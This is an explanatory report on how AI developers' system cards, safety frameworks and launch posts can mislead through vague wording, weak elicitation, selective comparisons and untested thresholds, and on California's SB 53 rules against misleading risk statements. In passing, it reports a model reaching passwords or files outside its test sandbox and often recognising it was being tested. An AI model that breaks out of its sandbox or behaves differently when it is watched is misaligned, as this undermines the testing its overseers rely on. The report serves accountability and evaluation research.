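# Accountability for Vague or Misleading Claims in AI Developers' Safety and Evaluation Reports

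## What do AI developers publish about safety, and what claims does it contain?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety reports on them. In these reports, a company describes its tests, gives the results and explains why it considers the model safe enough to use or release. Few outsiders can repeat the tests, which often require the company's private test questions and a copy of the model without safeguards, so governments, customers and investors rely largely on the company's own account. To hold a company accountable, someone must be able to check whether its claims are accurate, and the company must face some consequence if they are not. Both are difficult when a report misleads readers even though every sentence in it is true, or when its wording is so vague that no result could contradict it.

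### The documents

The main safety document is the system card, also called a model card or model report, which the developer writes and publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, came out on September 1 and runs to more than 200 pages. It covers evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) on subjects including biological weapons, hacking, honesty and office work. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, write that publishing this information gives the public evidence for safety claims and lets outside specialists criticise the testing.

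A system card can change after release, so anyone who wants to hold a developer to a claim needs to know which version contained it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and had logged six changes to it by the end of the month. One corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because OpenAI had misconfigured the earlier run. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI softened a passage on AI self-improvement in a later card on launch day.

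In the card, the developer applies rules it set earlier in its safety framework. The framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and states which safeguards the developer will have in place once a model crosses it. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind adopted a similar document within months of Anthropic's. The developer's staff have to follow the framework, and regulators and rival companies also read it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes Anthropic's policy as voluntary and as a "living document". Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023.

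Anthropic also publishes risk reports, the first of them in February 2026. A risk report covers all the company's models at a given date, whereas a system card concerns one release, and it describes how much danger remains with safeguards in place. The company promised a report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The August 2026 report describes the situation as of July 15, with some passages blacked out. Mowshowitz, one of the few people to review these documents at length, read all 186 pages, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credited the company with revealing a good deal that it did not have to disclose.

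Most people see these claims in a shorter form. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a blog post from the day Astra launched, reduces the system card to seven points. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, sums up a long assessment of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, as "low" and refers readers to the system card for the rest. Executives add assurances on press calls, and journalists report whichever of these they have to hand. In 2024 Lawrence Chan, a researcher on model evaluations, concluded in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that headline claims often mislead, while specific claims about test scores are "almost always correct". Chan based this on a handful of cases, most of them about ability rather than safety. If the pattern holds for safety claims, the misleading part will mostly be the wording around the numbers.

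### Five kinds of claim

Sentences in these documents differ in what it would take to prove them wrong.

Measured results are the easiest claims to check. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks, which test whether a model can plan every stage of acquiring a dangerous virus. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. A person with the records of the runs could confirm or refute those figures in an afternoon. But scores also depend on the developer's choices. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests do badly on such tasks, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version that it had trained without refusals. The effort a developer puts into drawing out a model's full ability, known as elicitation, can also change a score substantially. Reed and colleagues compared three system cards from spring 2025 with a reporting checklist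 and found that none gave full details of elicitation.

Developers go a step further when they infer from test results that a model is safe. In the same card, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", meaning that the model cannot replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic reasons that the model has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch, but says it holds this conclusion with some uncertainty. No single score can contradict such a conclusion, because the company weighs many results together and has not published the weights. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reviewed the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Reed and colleagues had earlier searched the 2025 cards for stated conditions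 under which the developer would give up its conclusion, and found no concrete ones.

A result and an inference are easy to confuse when they appear together. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also reports Anthropic's finding that the model used passwords or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, in an environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The percentage is a measurement, but the "low" rating is a judgment based on this test and several other sources, so a reader could accept the percentage and dispute the rating. Anthropic notes that the model often suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict.

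Developers also make claims about how they carried out their work. OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra card that it "implemented strict controls for training and evaluations" after the Hugging Face incident, a security breach at another AI company that involved two models OpenAI was testing. Strictness can't be measured, and OpenAI could defend the word for almost any serious set of controls. Other claims in the same passage are more definite. OpenAI states that it encrypts saved copies of the model and that its monitoring system alerts people who can stop a task. These claims are either true or false, although only someone with access to OpenAI's internal systems could check them.

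A statement of compliance is a developer's claim to have followed its own framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places three models in the "High" category for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, under a framework that OpenAI wrote and applied itself. It also states that OpenAI has put in place safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

Whether a compliance claim is true can depend on a single verb. Under Anthropic's policy, one threshold for automated AI research applies when the company observes *or expects* AI to double the pace of progress. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross it, partly because the company did not "observe" such a doubling. In November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. That statement is in its S-1 (the document a company files with the US securities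 regulator before selling shares to the public), and thezvi quotes the passage. Both statements can be accurate, since one concerns a particular model and the other the company's overall rate of progress, but reading only one would give a different impression from reading both.

The last kind of claim is a promise about the future, and this kind varies most in how strongly it is worded. Before the Astra launch, OpenAI promised to give more details of its safety testing in the system card, which anyone could check on launch day. For models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its current protections or replace them with equally robust ones, but reserves the right to change the specifics. It describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, as "not hard commitments". The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of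 new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports a still weaker statement from a press call, where OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said developers "have to be willing to slow down" when their confidence in safety is insufficient. His remark describes an attitude, and no later event would clearly break it. A promise is not yet true or false about the future when someone makes it, but it can be false about the present if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it.

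### Three faults

A hypothetical test shows how such claims go wrong. Suppose testers try 500 times to get bomb-making instructions out of a model, 400 times in English and 100 times in other languages. A fair sentence reporting the results would be: "The model gave usable instructions in 40 of 500 attempts: 4 of 400 in English and 36 of 100 in other languages."

| Fault | The sentence rewritten |
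| --- | --- |
| False statement | "The model gave usable instructions in 4 of 500 attempts." |
| True statement that misleads | "In 400 attempts in English, the model gave usable instructions only 4 times." |
| Statement too vague to be true or false | "The model proved highly resistant to requests for bomb-making instructions." |

The test log is enough to disprove the false sentence. Every word of the misleading sentence matches the log, but a reader who takes 1% as the model's overall failure rate is wrong by a factor of eight. To prove that the sentence misleads, a critic has to know about the other 100 attempts and then argue about what readers would naturally conclude. Lawyers call such a sentence a half-truth. Giving the good figure in the summary and the bad one in an appendix on page 180 would be selective emphasis, which is milder because both figures are in the document.

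The log can't be used to decide whether the vague sentence is true. The model resisted 92% of the attempts, which the developer can call high resistance and a critic can call alarming, and they have no agreed scale for deciding who is right. The sentence may still mislead people, so its vagueness is a problem for courts and regulators as well as for careful readers.

Sentences in these reports often combine precise and vague claims. In its overview, OpenAI describes Astra as "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks. That figure can be checked and found false. "Better aligned" is less precise, but a set of tests that all found Astra less aligned would count against it. The phrase "significantly more robust", a few lines earlier, also claims an improvement, but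 readers cannot tell from it how large the improvement is. OpenAI also reports in the overview that Astra has become harder to monitor.

### What the law asks about a faulty statement

Showing that a statement is false or misleading is seldom enough to hold a company responsible for it, because most laws on the subject set further conditions.

One requirement is materiality, meaning that the statement has to matter to the decisions of the people it addresses. According to the change log in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on several charts after releasing the card. The wrong label probably changed no one's decisions. A wrong figure for how often a model helps with bomb-making would matter, at least to a regulator or a school considering buying access. Materiality depends on the audience. A threshold that forces a company to delay a product may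 matter greatly to an investor but not at all to someone who uses the product to write letters.

Scienter is the state of mind that some laws require before they punish a false statement, usually knowledge that it was false or reckless indifference to whether it was true. Other laws require only carelessness, or apply regardless of the company's state of mind. OpenAI's first HealthBench scores for Astra were wrong for nineteen days. The company attributed this to a configuration error, and an honest error of that kind is not scienter. Scienter is harder to apply to large organisations, because the engineer who saw the bad result and the person who wrote the reassuring summary may never have spoken to each other.

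The burden of proof, which normally falls on the accuser, determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a civil case, the accuser must usually show that the accusation is more likely true than not, and in a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. This burden is heavy for safety claims because the developer holds the logs, the test questions and the model. In the invented example, an accuser who never learns of the 100 attempts in other languages has no case. Some rules shift part of the burden to the company by requiring it to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, which is known as substantiation.

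A legal duty to publish also differs from a duty not to mislead, which generally lets a company stay silent but forbids it to deceive if it speaks. A developer can therefore publish a 200-page card as required and still break the duty not to mislead with one sentence in it. A developer that no law requires to report on its tests may still be liable for a deceptive blog post about them.

Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to publish some safety information. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet those requirements, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. The same assurance could appear in both documents and might be subject to different laws in each.

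## How can a safety report mislead without a false sentence?

Most of the choices that make a safety report misleading come before anyone writes it. Developers decide which version of the model to test, which tools to give it, how many tries to allow and which other scores to print beside the result. They can then describe the result accurately and still leave readers with a wrong idea of what the model can do.

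A high score in a launch post attracts customers, so a developer gains by testing its model under the best possible conditions. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer gains from a low score, which lets it release the model with fewer safeguards. The same choices about test conditions can distort both kinds of score. Several of the best-documented disputes concern scores in mathematics and conversation, because outsiders can repeat those tests more easily than tests on biological weapons.

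### Results without a threshold

A test result is evidence of safety only if some other result would have been evidence of danger. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the latest reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with this in mind. Stein-Perlman compared each company's conclusions about biological weapons and hacking with its published results, and found that the companies mostly didn't explain how they got from the results to the conclusions.

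OpenAI's report on its o3 model is the best example. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, an ability that would have put them in its high-risk category. It gave results from four biology tests. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be informative, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat human experts. A reader could easily conclude from these scores that o3 already belonged in the high-risk category. OpenAI may have had good reasons for placing it just below, but it didn't give them.

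The hacking results had a similar gap. OpenAI argued that its models were not dangerous because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level exercises in breaking into computer systems. Its Deep Research model had solved 70% of those exercises without internet access, and OpenAI never said what percentage would have been sufficient. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon, which would also be true of a model that helped with nine stages out of ten.

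Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly without explaining what they meant or which tests decided the outcome. For a test on three simulated networks, it reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an older model, which had already broken into two of them. Changes between reports are even harder to notice. Anthropic had written that one set of biology questions could no longer rule out danger because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did too well on it. According to Stein-Perlman, the company didn't repeat that warning in the Claude 4 report or mention having given it.

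No company answered in its own name in the discussion below the post. One commenter defended the high thresholds, arguing that current tests are far easier than real work, which demands long memory and learning on the job, so even an excellent score proves little. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't excuse the reports. If a test is much easier than the real task, failing it is good evidence that a model is safe, but passing it is evidence of very little. A company whose model passes needs some other reason to call the model safe, and should state it. Separately, Stein-Perlman did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions much.

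Within months the companies had changed their claim. Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. They based their case for safety on safeguards against misuse instead of on what the models couldn't do. This answers part of the criticism, since a company that admits possible danger no longer needs a test score that rules it out. But readers must now judge whether the safeguards work, which is no easier from outside the company. Thresholds for single tests have also become clearer, as with Anthropic's virology tasks in 2026, though Anthropic hasn't published how it weights the evidence to reach its overall conclusion.

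Safety frameworks have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored the companies' frameworks between 8% and 35%. Almost none specified a level of ability at which the company would pause development.

### What the reports leave out

Stein-Perlman chose striking examples, and acknowledged doing so for elicitation. A more systematic comparison became possible in August 2025, when *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests related to chemical and biological weapons. The three lead authors each worked separately on a checklist of common shortcomings, then revised it with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil-society groups and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the human experts used for comparison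 and the results that would refute the conclusion. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and none otherwise.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard that October to the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards predate the standard, and the team chose them because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, then settled their disagreements together with the third author. The team then invited the companies to object.

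OpenAI's card met at least in part 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in Anthropic's card met 11 of 23, and the best in Google's met 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues also combined the best entry on each criterion from any of the cards, and counted 16 of 23 criteria at least partly met, including eight fully met. Companies could therefore improve a good deal just by copying one another. No card met the remaining seven criteria, which include giving a sample question.

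These scores measure disclosure, and a badly documented conclusion can still be correct. But one of the team's case studies shows how much an omission can matter. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed only steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though the comparison is rough on one test because the experts had faced a harder format. Even if every number in Google's chart was right, readers could not learn from it that the model was performing at expert level.

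The comparison covers three documents and one subject. Reed and colleagues believe reporting has become more detailed over time, and call for repeating the comparison on newer cards.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation can be weak because testers forget to give the model a tool that any real user would have, let it give up early, or mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. In a set of hacking tests, Meta did not let the models use tools or reason step by step, and it concluded from their low scores that they were far from dangerous. According to Stein-Perlman, when other researchers repeated the tests with those aids, the score on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the models weren't dangerous hackers, but its tests gave it no grounds for that conclusion.

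Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet raise a similar doubt. On some AI research tasks, the company reported a score of 0.24 for the new model and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR, an independent testing group, had earlier reported 0.51 for the predecessor on the same tasks, more than twice Anthropic's score for the new model. Anthropic stated that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but allows that the company may have had a good reason for the difference and failed to explain it.

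The effect persists in newer models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set of tools, and 99.9% with a more powerful set. Both figures come from the foundation that runs the test. A developer advertising the model would probably quote the higher figure. If the test measured the ability to help build weapons, the developer could quote the lower figure just as accurately, and the model would look less dangerous.

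OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 card that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model might do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the point to harmful behaviour, noting that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst possible, so most risk evaluations tend to underestimate it. No amount of testing can fully establish what a model might do, because someone may later find a better method. Companies also have reasons to keep their methods private, since the details could help attackers or competitors, but they can still say how much effort they put into testing. Readers need that information to tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a weak test.

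### Choosing the comparison

Scores mean little without a comparison, and the developer usually picks the comparison. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's results with those OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. Chan found that a newer version of GPT-4, already on sale, beat Claude on more than half of the tests they had in common. OpenAI likewise reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on a test of general knowledge, having let the model reason step by step, next to scores from models that had answered directly. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested in the same way as the others. The caption mentioned the method used for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had been at a disadvantage.

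Developers also change their methods from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's analysis of the coding test SWE-bench Verified, traces how companies ran that test. Anthropic used 489 of its 500 tasks for one model and all 500 for the next, and later averaged the results over 5 runs, then 25, then 5 again. OpenAI used 477 tasks throughout. People compared these numbers as though they measured the same thing. The paper attributes the differences to equipment failures that ruin some of the runs in the hectic weeks before a launch, when nobody wants to delay the release to repeat them.

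The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has corrected its results or made them look better. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement from September 3 and 4. The reported hallucination rate, the share of answers in which Astra made things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI's reported mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs and that it had changed the figures to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, and an engineer who leads evaluation work at another company told Forlini that late revisions are common.

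That explanation is plausible, but readers had no way to check it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. The gap between 4.2% and 2% is about two answers on a 100-question test, which could easily be chance, but 220 answers on a 10,000-question test, which calls for an explanation.

### Testing one model and releasing another

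In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, published its own measurement on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025), after OpenAI had released o3 to the public. Epoch found that the released model solved about 10%.

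OpenAI's score of about 25 percent for o3 and Epoch's of about 10 percent could both have been accurate. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could use a great deal of computing power on each problem. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10* (2025) reports that OpenAI had also published a lower score, which matched Epoch's. Epoch used a newer set of 290 problems, while an earlier set had 180. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version, stated that every released version used less computing power, and OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had tuned the public model for speed and everyday use. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports both statements. According to The Decoder's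 *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the public model was also significantly weaker on the foundation's reasoning tests.

A careful listener in December could have worked out that 25% was a best case, but not that the model behind it would never go on sale. Viewers of the demonstration also didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test, which became widely known only in January. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI owned 300 of the questions and had access to the solutions for all but 50 of them. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI used the questions in training, but it affects how much weight the score deserves. The scores are now out of date, since Astra has reached 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

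Meta's launch text for Llama 4 Maverick, in April 2025, was a less innocent case. In the text, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Meta praised the model's value for money and added that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. On that website, also known as Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The word "experimental" was the reader's only clue that the score belonged to a different model from the one Meta was releasing.

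LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, several older rivals, including GPT-4o, beat it, according to AiNews.

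Meta responded that it regularly experiments with different versions. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had entered this one under an accurate name. Meta also denied artificially boosting its scores. But Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

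Meta had also tried many versions before launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 that Meta had tested privately on the site, which let a few companies do this and publish only the score they liked best. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a competitor on the same leaderboard, but their statistical point holds regardless. If 27 versions are equally good and each score contains some random error, the highest score will, on average, be about two standard errors too high, even if nobody falsifies anything (a standard error is the typical size of the random error in one score). Similarly, a developer that tested several versions for dangerous behaviour and published only the lowest rate would tend to report a rate that was too low. Medicine has long had the same problem with companies that publish only their favourable trials.

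The main worry about testing a different version of a model from the one released is that training may continue after the tests. If the released model is more capable than the tested one, the results understate what it can do. Testing a different version is sometimes the more honest choice, however, as when Anthropic took biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from a version without refusals.

### Proxy tests

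Developers can't let people build a biological weapon to test whether a model helps them, so they use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work, and infer the dangerous ability from the score. This inference fails if the score stops correlating with the ability.

An accurate benchmark score can mislead readers without anyone noticing, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The test measures whether a model can fix faults in real software, and developers long cited it as a sign of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company had stopped using it. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and rising scores increasingly reflected that exposure instead of skill. Developers who had reported such scores had given true numbers that no longer measured what readers thought they did. A few months later, OpenAI's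 *Separating signal from noise* warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

A proxy can also hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% in this format and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably reached its ceiling. This looks accidental, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation on format only after o3's system card came out. A reader of the card would still have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

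Outsiders can't judge whether a test is a good proxy for a dangerous ability if they can't see any of its questions. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but its system card gave no example. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested looking up facts or planning a project, which are very different abilities. Publishing real questions carries some risk, but Reed and colleagues suggest printing one with the sensitive parts removed.

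### "No evidence of"

Testing a model with only one attempt per task can understate the risk it poses, because a real attacker can keep trying. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for its model on AI research tasks, based on one attempt per task. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a 10% success rate could probably be raised easily. Stein-Perlman, who reports both cases, criticises Anthropic for later giving its models only one try at such tasks.

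The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see *n* failures and no successes, they can ask how large *p* could be without making that outcome very surprising. Taking "very surprising" to mean a chance below 5%, they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and get an upper bound:

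*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is 5.8%. A model with that success rate would fail all 50 attempts about one time in twenty. To bring the bound below 1%, testers need 299 attempts without a success.

Suppose the true success rate is 5%, which 50 failures do not rule out. An attacker who tries 20 times will fail every time with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. The table shows what a developer could fairly write after 50 failures.

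| Sentence in the report | Do 50 failures support it? |
| --- | --- |
| "The model failed in all 50 attempts." | Yes |
| "With 95% confidence, the success rate under these conditions is below 6%." | Yes, if the attempts were independent |
| "We found no evidence that the model can do this." | Yes, but five failures would support it equally well, and they leave room for a rate of 45% |
| "The model cannot do this." | No |
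| "The model would be of no use to a persistent attacker." | No, since a 5% rate gives 64% over 20 attempts |

The third sentence deserves the most scrutiny because it is true however little the testers did, and it is easier to write when they search less.

The arithmetic holds only if the attempts are independent. Fifty attempts with the same badly worded prompt are closer to one attempt than to fifty, because whatever made the first one fail will probably make the others fail too. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test, so it doesn't cover a user with better tools. In the developer's favour, repeated attempts mainly help an attacker who can recognise success. A hacker knows when he has got into a system, but a novice with 20 different recipes for a virus may have no idea which of them works.

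More attempts also don't help when a model suspects it is being tested, as Mythos 5.2 often did, because it could recognise the extra attempts as tests too.

A claim that a model lacks a worrying ability can therefore be fair only if it describes the search for that ability. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which proposes rules for papers at a leading AI conference, lists among safety claims those that a worrying ability is absent "under a stated evaluation regime". Another team can try to refute a claim qualified in this way.

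A well-described test can still produce a misleading negative result, as a study of GPT-4 and biological weapons shows. OpenAI divided the work of making a weapon into five stages and compared people who had the model with people who did not. According to Chan, students with GPT-4 did better at three of the stages and experts with it did better at all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate questions, applied a standard correction that made the threshold for statistical significance five times stricter, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages are parts of a single task, and that adding the results together gives a significant effect for people with some expertise. The correction makes false alarms less likely but makes missing a real effect more likely. That is sensible when a false alarm is the more serious mistake, but in a test for dangerous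 abilities, missing a real effect is more serious.

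## Which AI laws forbid misleading statements about risk?

Three American states have passed laws that forbid developers of the most powerful AI models from misleading people about catastrophic risk. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois copied its key sentences almost word for word, and their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act instead sets fines for developers that give regulators misleading information.

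### What SB 53 makes developers publish

The main rules are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which applies to frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

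Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased models against theft. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The legislature left the content to the companies. Developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage these risks, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for lawmakers.

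However, the developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the plan it has written, which makes the plan a legal duty. This gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer loose wording, because a vague commitment is hard to break. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model is about this kind of wording.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can meet these requirements in its system card, a document that companies used to publish voluntarily.

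The word "summaries" lets developers leave out a lot. The section doesn't require a developer to state how many attempts it made, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities or what score would have changed its conclusion. A company could omit most of the details that Reed and colleagues found missing from system cards in 2025 and still satisfy this part of the law. The section encourages developers to follow the industry's best practice but doesn't require it.

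### The two bans

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks.

Both bans cover statements outside the documents that the law requires, so a launch post or a remark on a press call could violate them. Because the bans cover misleading statements as well as false ones, a developer can't defend itself just by showing that each sentence was accurate. The section doesn't define "materially" or "misleading", so courts will have to decide what they mean.

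The first ban covers a narrow range of subjects. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Risks from information easily found elsewhere don't count.

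Most of the well-known disputes about test scores therefore fall outside SB 53. OpenAI's changing figures for how often Astra makes things up don't concern catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and neither does Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4. Misleading claims about how a chatbot treats suicidal users, or about whether a model gives instructions for making ordinary explosive bombs, would also fall outside the law. The ban covers statements like OpenAI's unexplained conclusion about o3 and biological weapons, but OpenAI published that conclusion in April 2025, before the law existed.

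The second ban depends on which document a company designates as its legal framework. Anthropic designates its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the second ban might not apply if the company misled people about following its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The first ban probably would apply, since that policy is largely about managing catastrophic risk.

### Honest and reasonable

Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions, so an honest belief is no defence if it was unreasonable.

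Suppose the invented test described earlier had been about nerve agents, and the developer announced the 1% failure rate from its English attempts as the model's overall rate. If the announcement's writer knew that the 100 attempts in other languages had gone far worse and left them out to make the model look safer, the statement was not made in good faith, and the exception would not apply. If the writer sincerely believed the figure but never asked whether anyone had tested other languages, the statement was honest but quite possibly unreasonable, in which case the exception would not apply either. If a fault in the testing software had hidden the 100 attempts and normal checks would not have found the fault, the developer could probably meet both conditions.

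SB 53 is stricter than a law that requires scienter, because the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone knew the statement was false, and a careless developer can be liable. The reasonableness condition also matters for large organisations, where everyone involved may have acted honestly. If a company had no procedure for passing bad results to its writers, it would be hard to argue that the resulting statement was reasonable. The relevant section of SB 53 doesn't specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness, though courts often place that burden on the party relying on an exception.

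The good-faith exception covers only statements. If a developer honestly misreads its own framework and releases a model without a promised safeguard, it might be excused for saying that it had complied. It could still be liable for failing to comply, which is a separate violation with no such exception.

### Penalties

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue under this section, though a customer, competitor or safety group that spots a misleading system card can complain to the attorney general.

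A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold for counting as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The total could rise if a court counted each misleading statement separately, but the section doesn't specify whether the same sentence in a system card, a blog post and an interview counts as one violation or three.

The first ban applies to all frontier developers, but the penalty applies only to large ones. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold would break the law by misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it would face no penalty under this section. To seek one, the attorney general would need another statute, perhaps the Unfair Competition Law.

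### What the legislature took out

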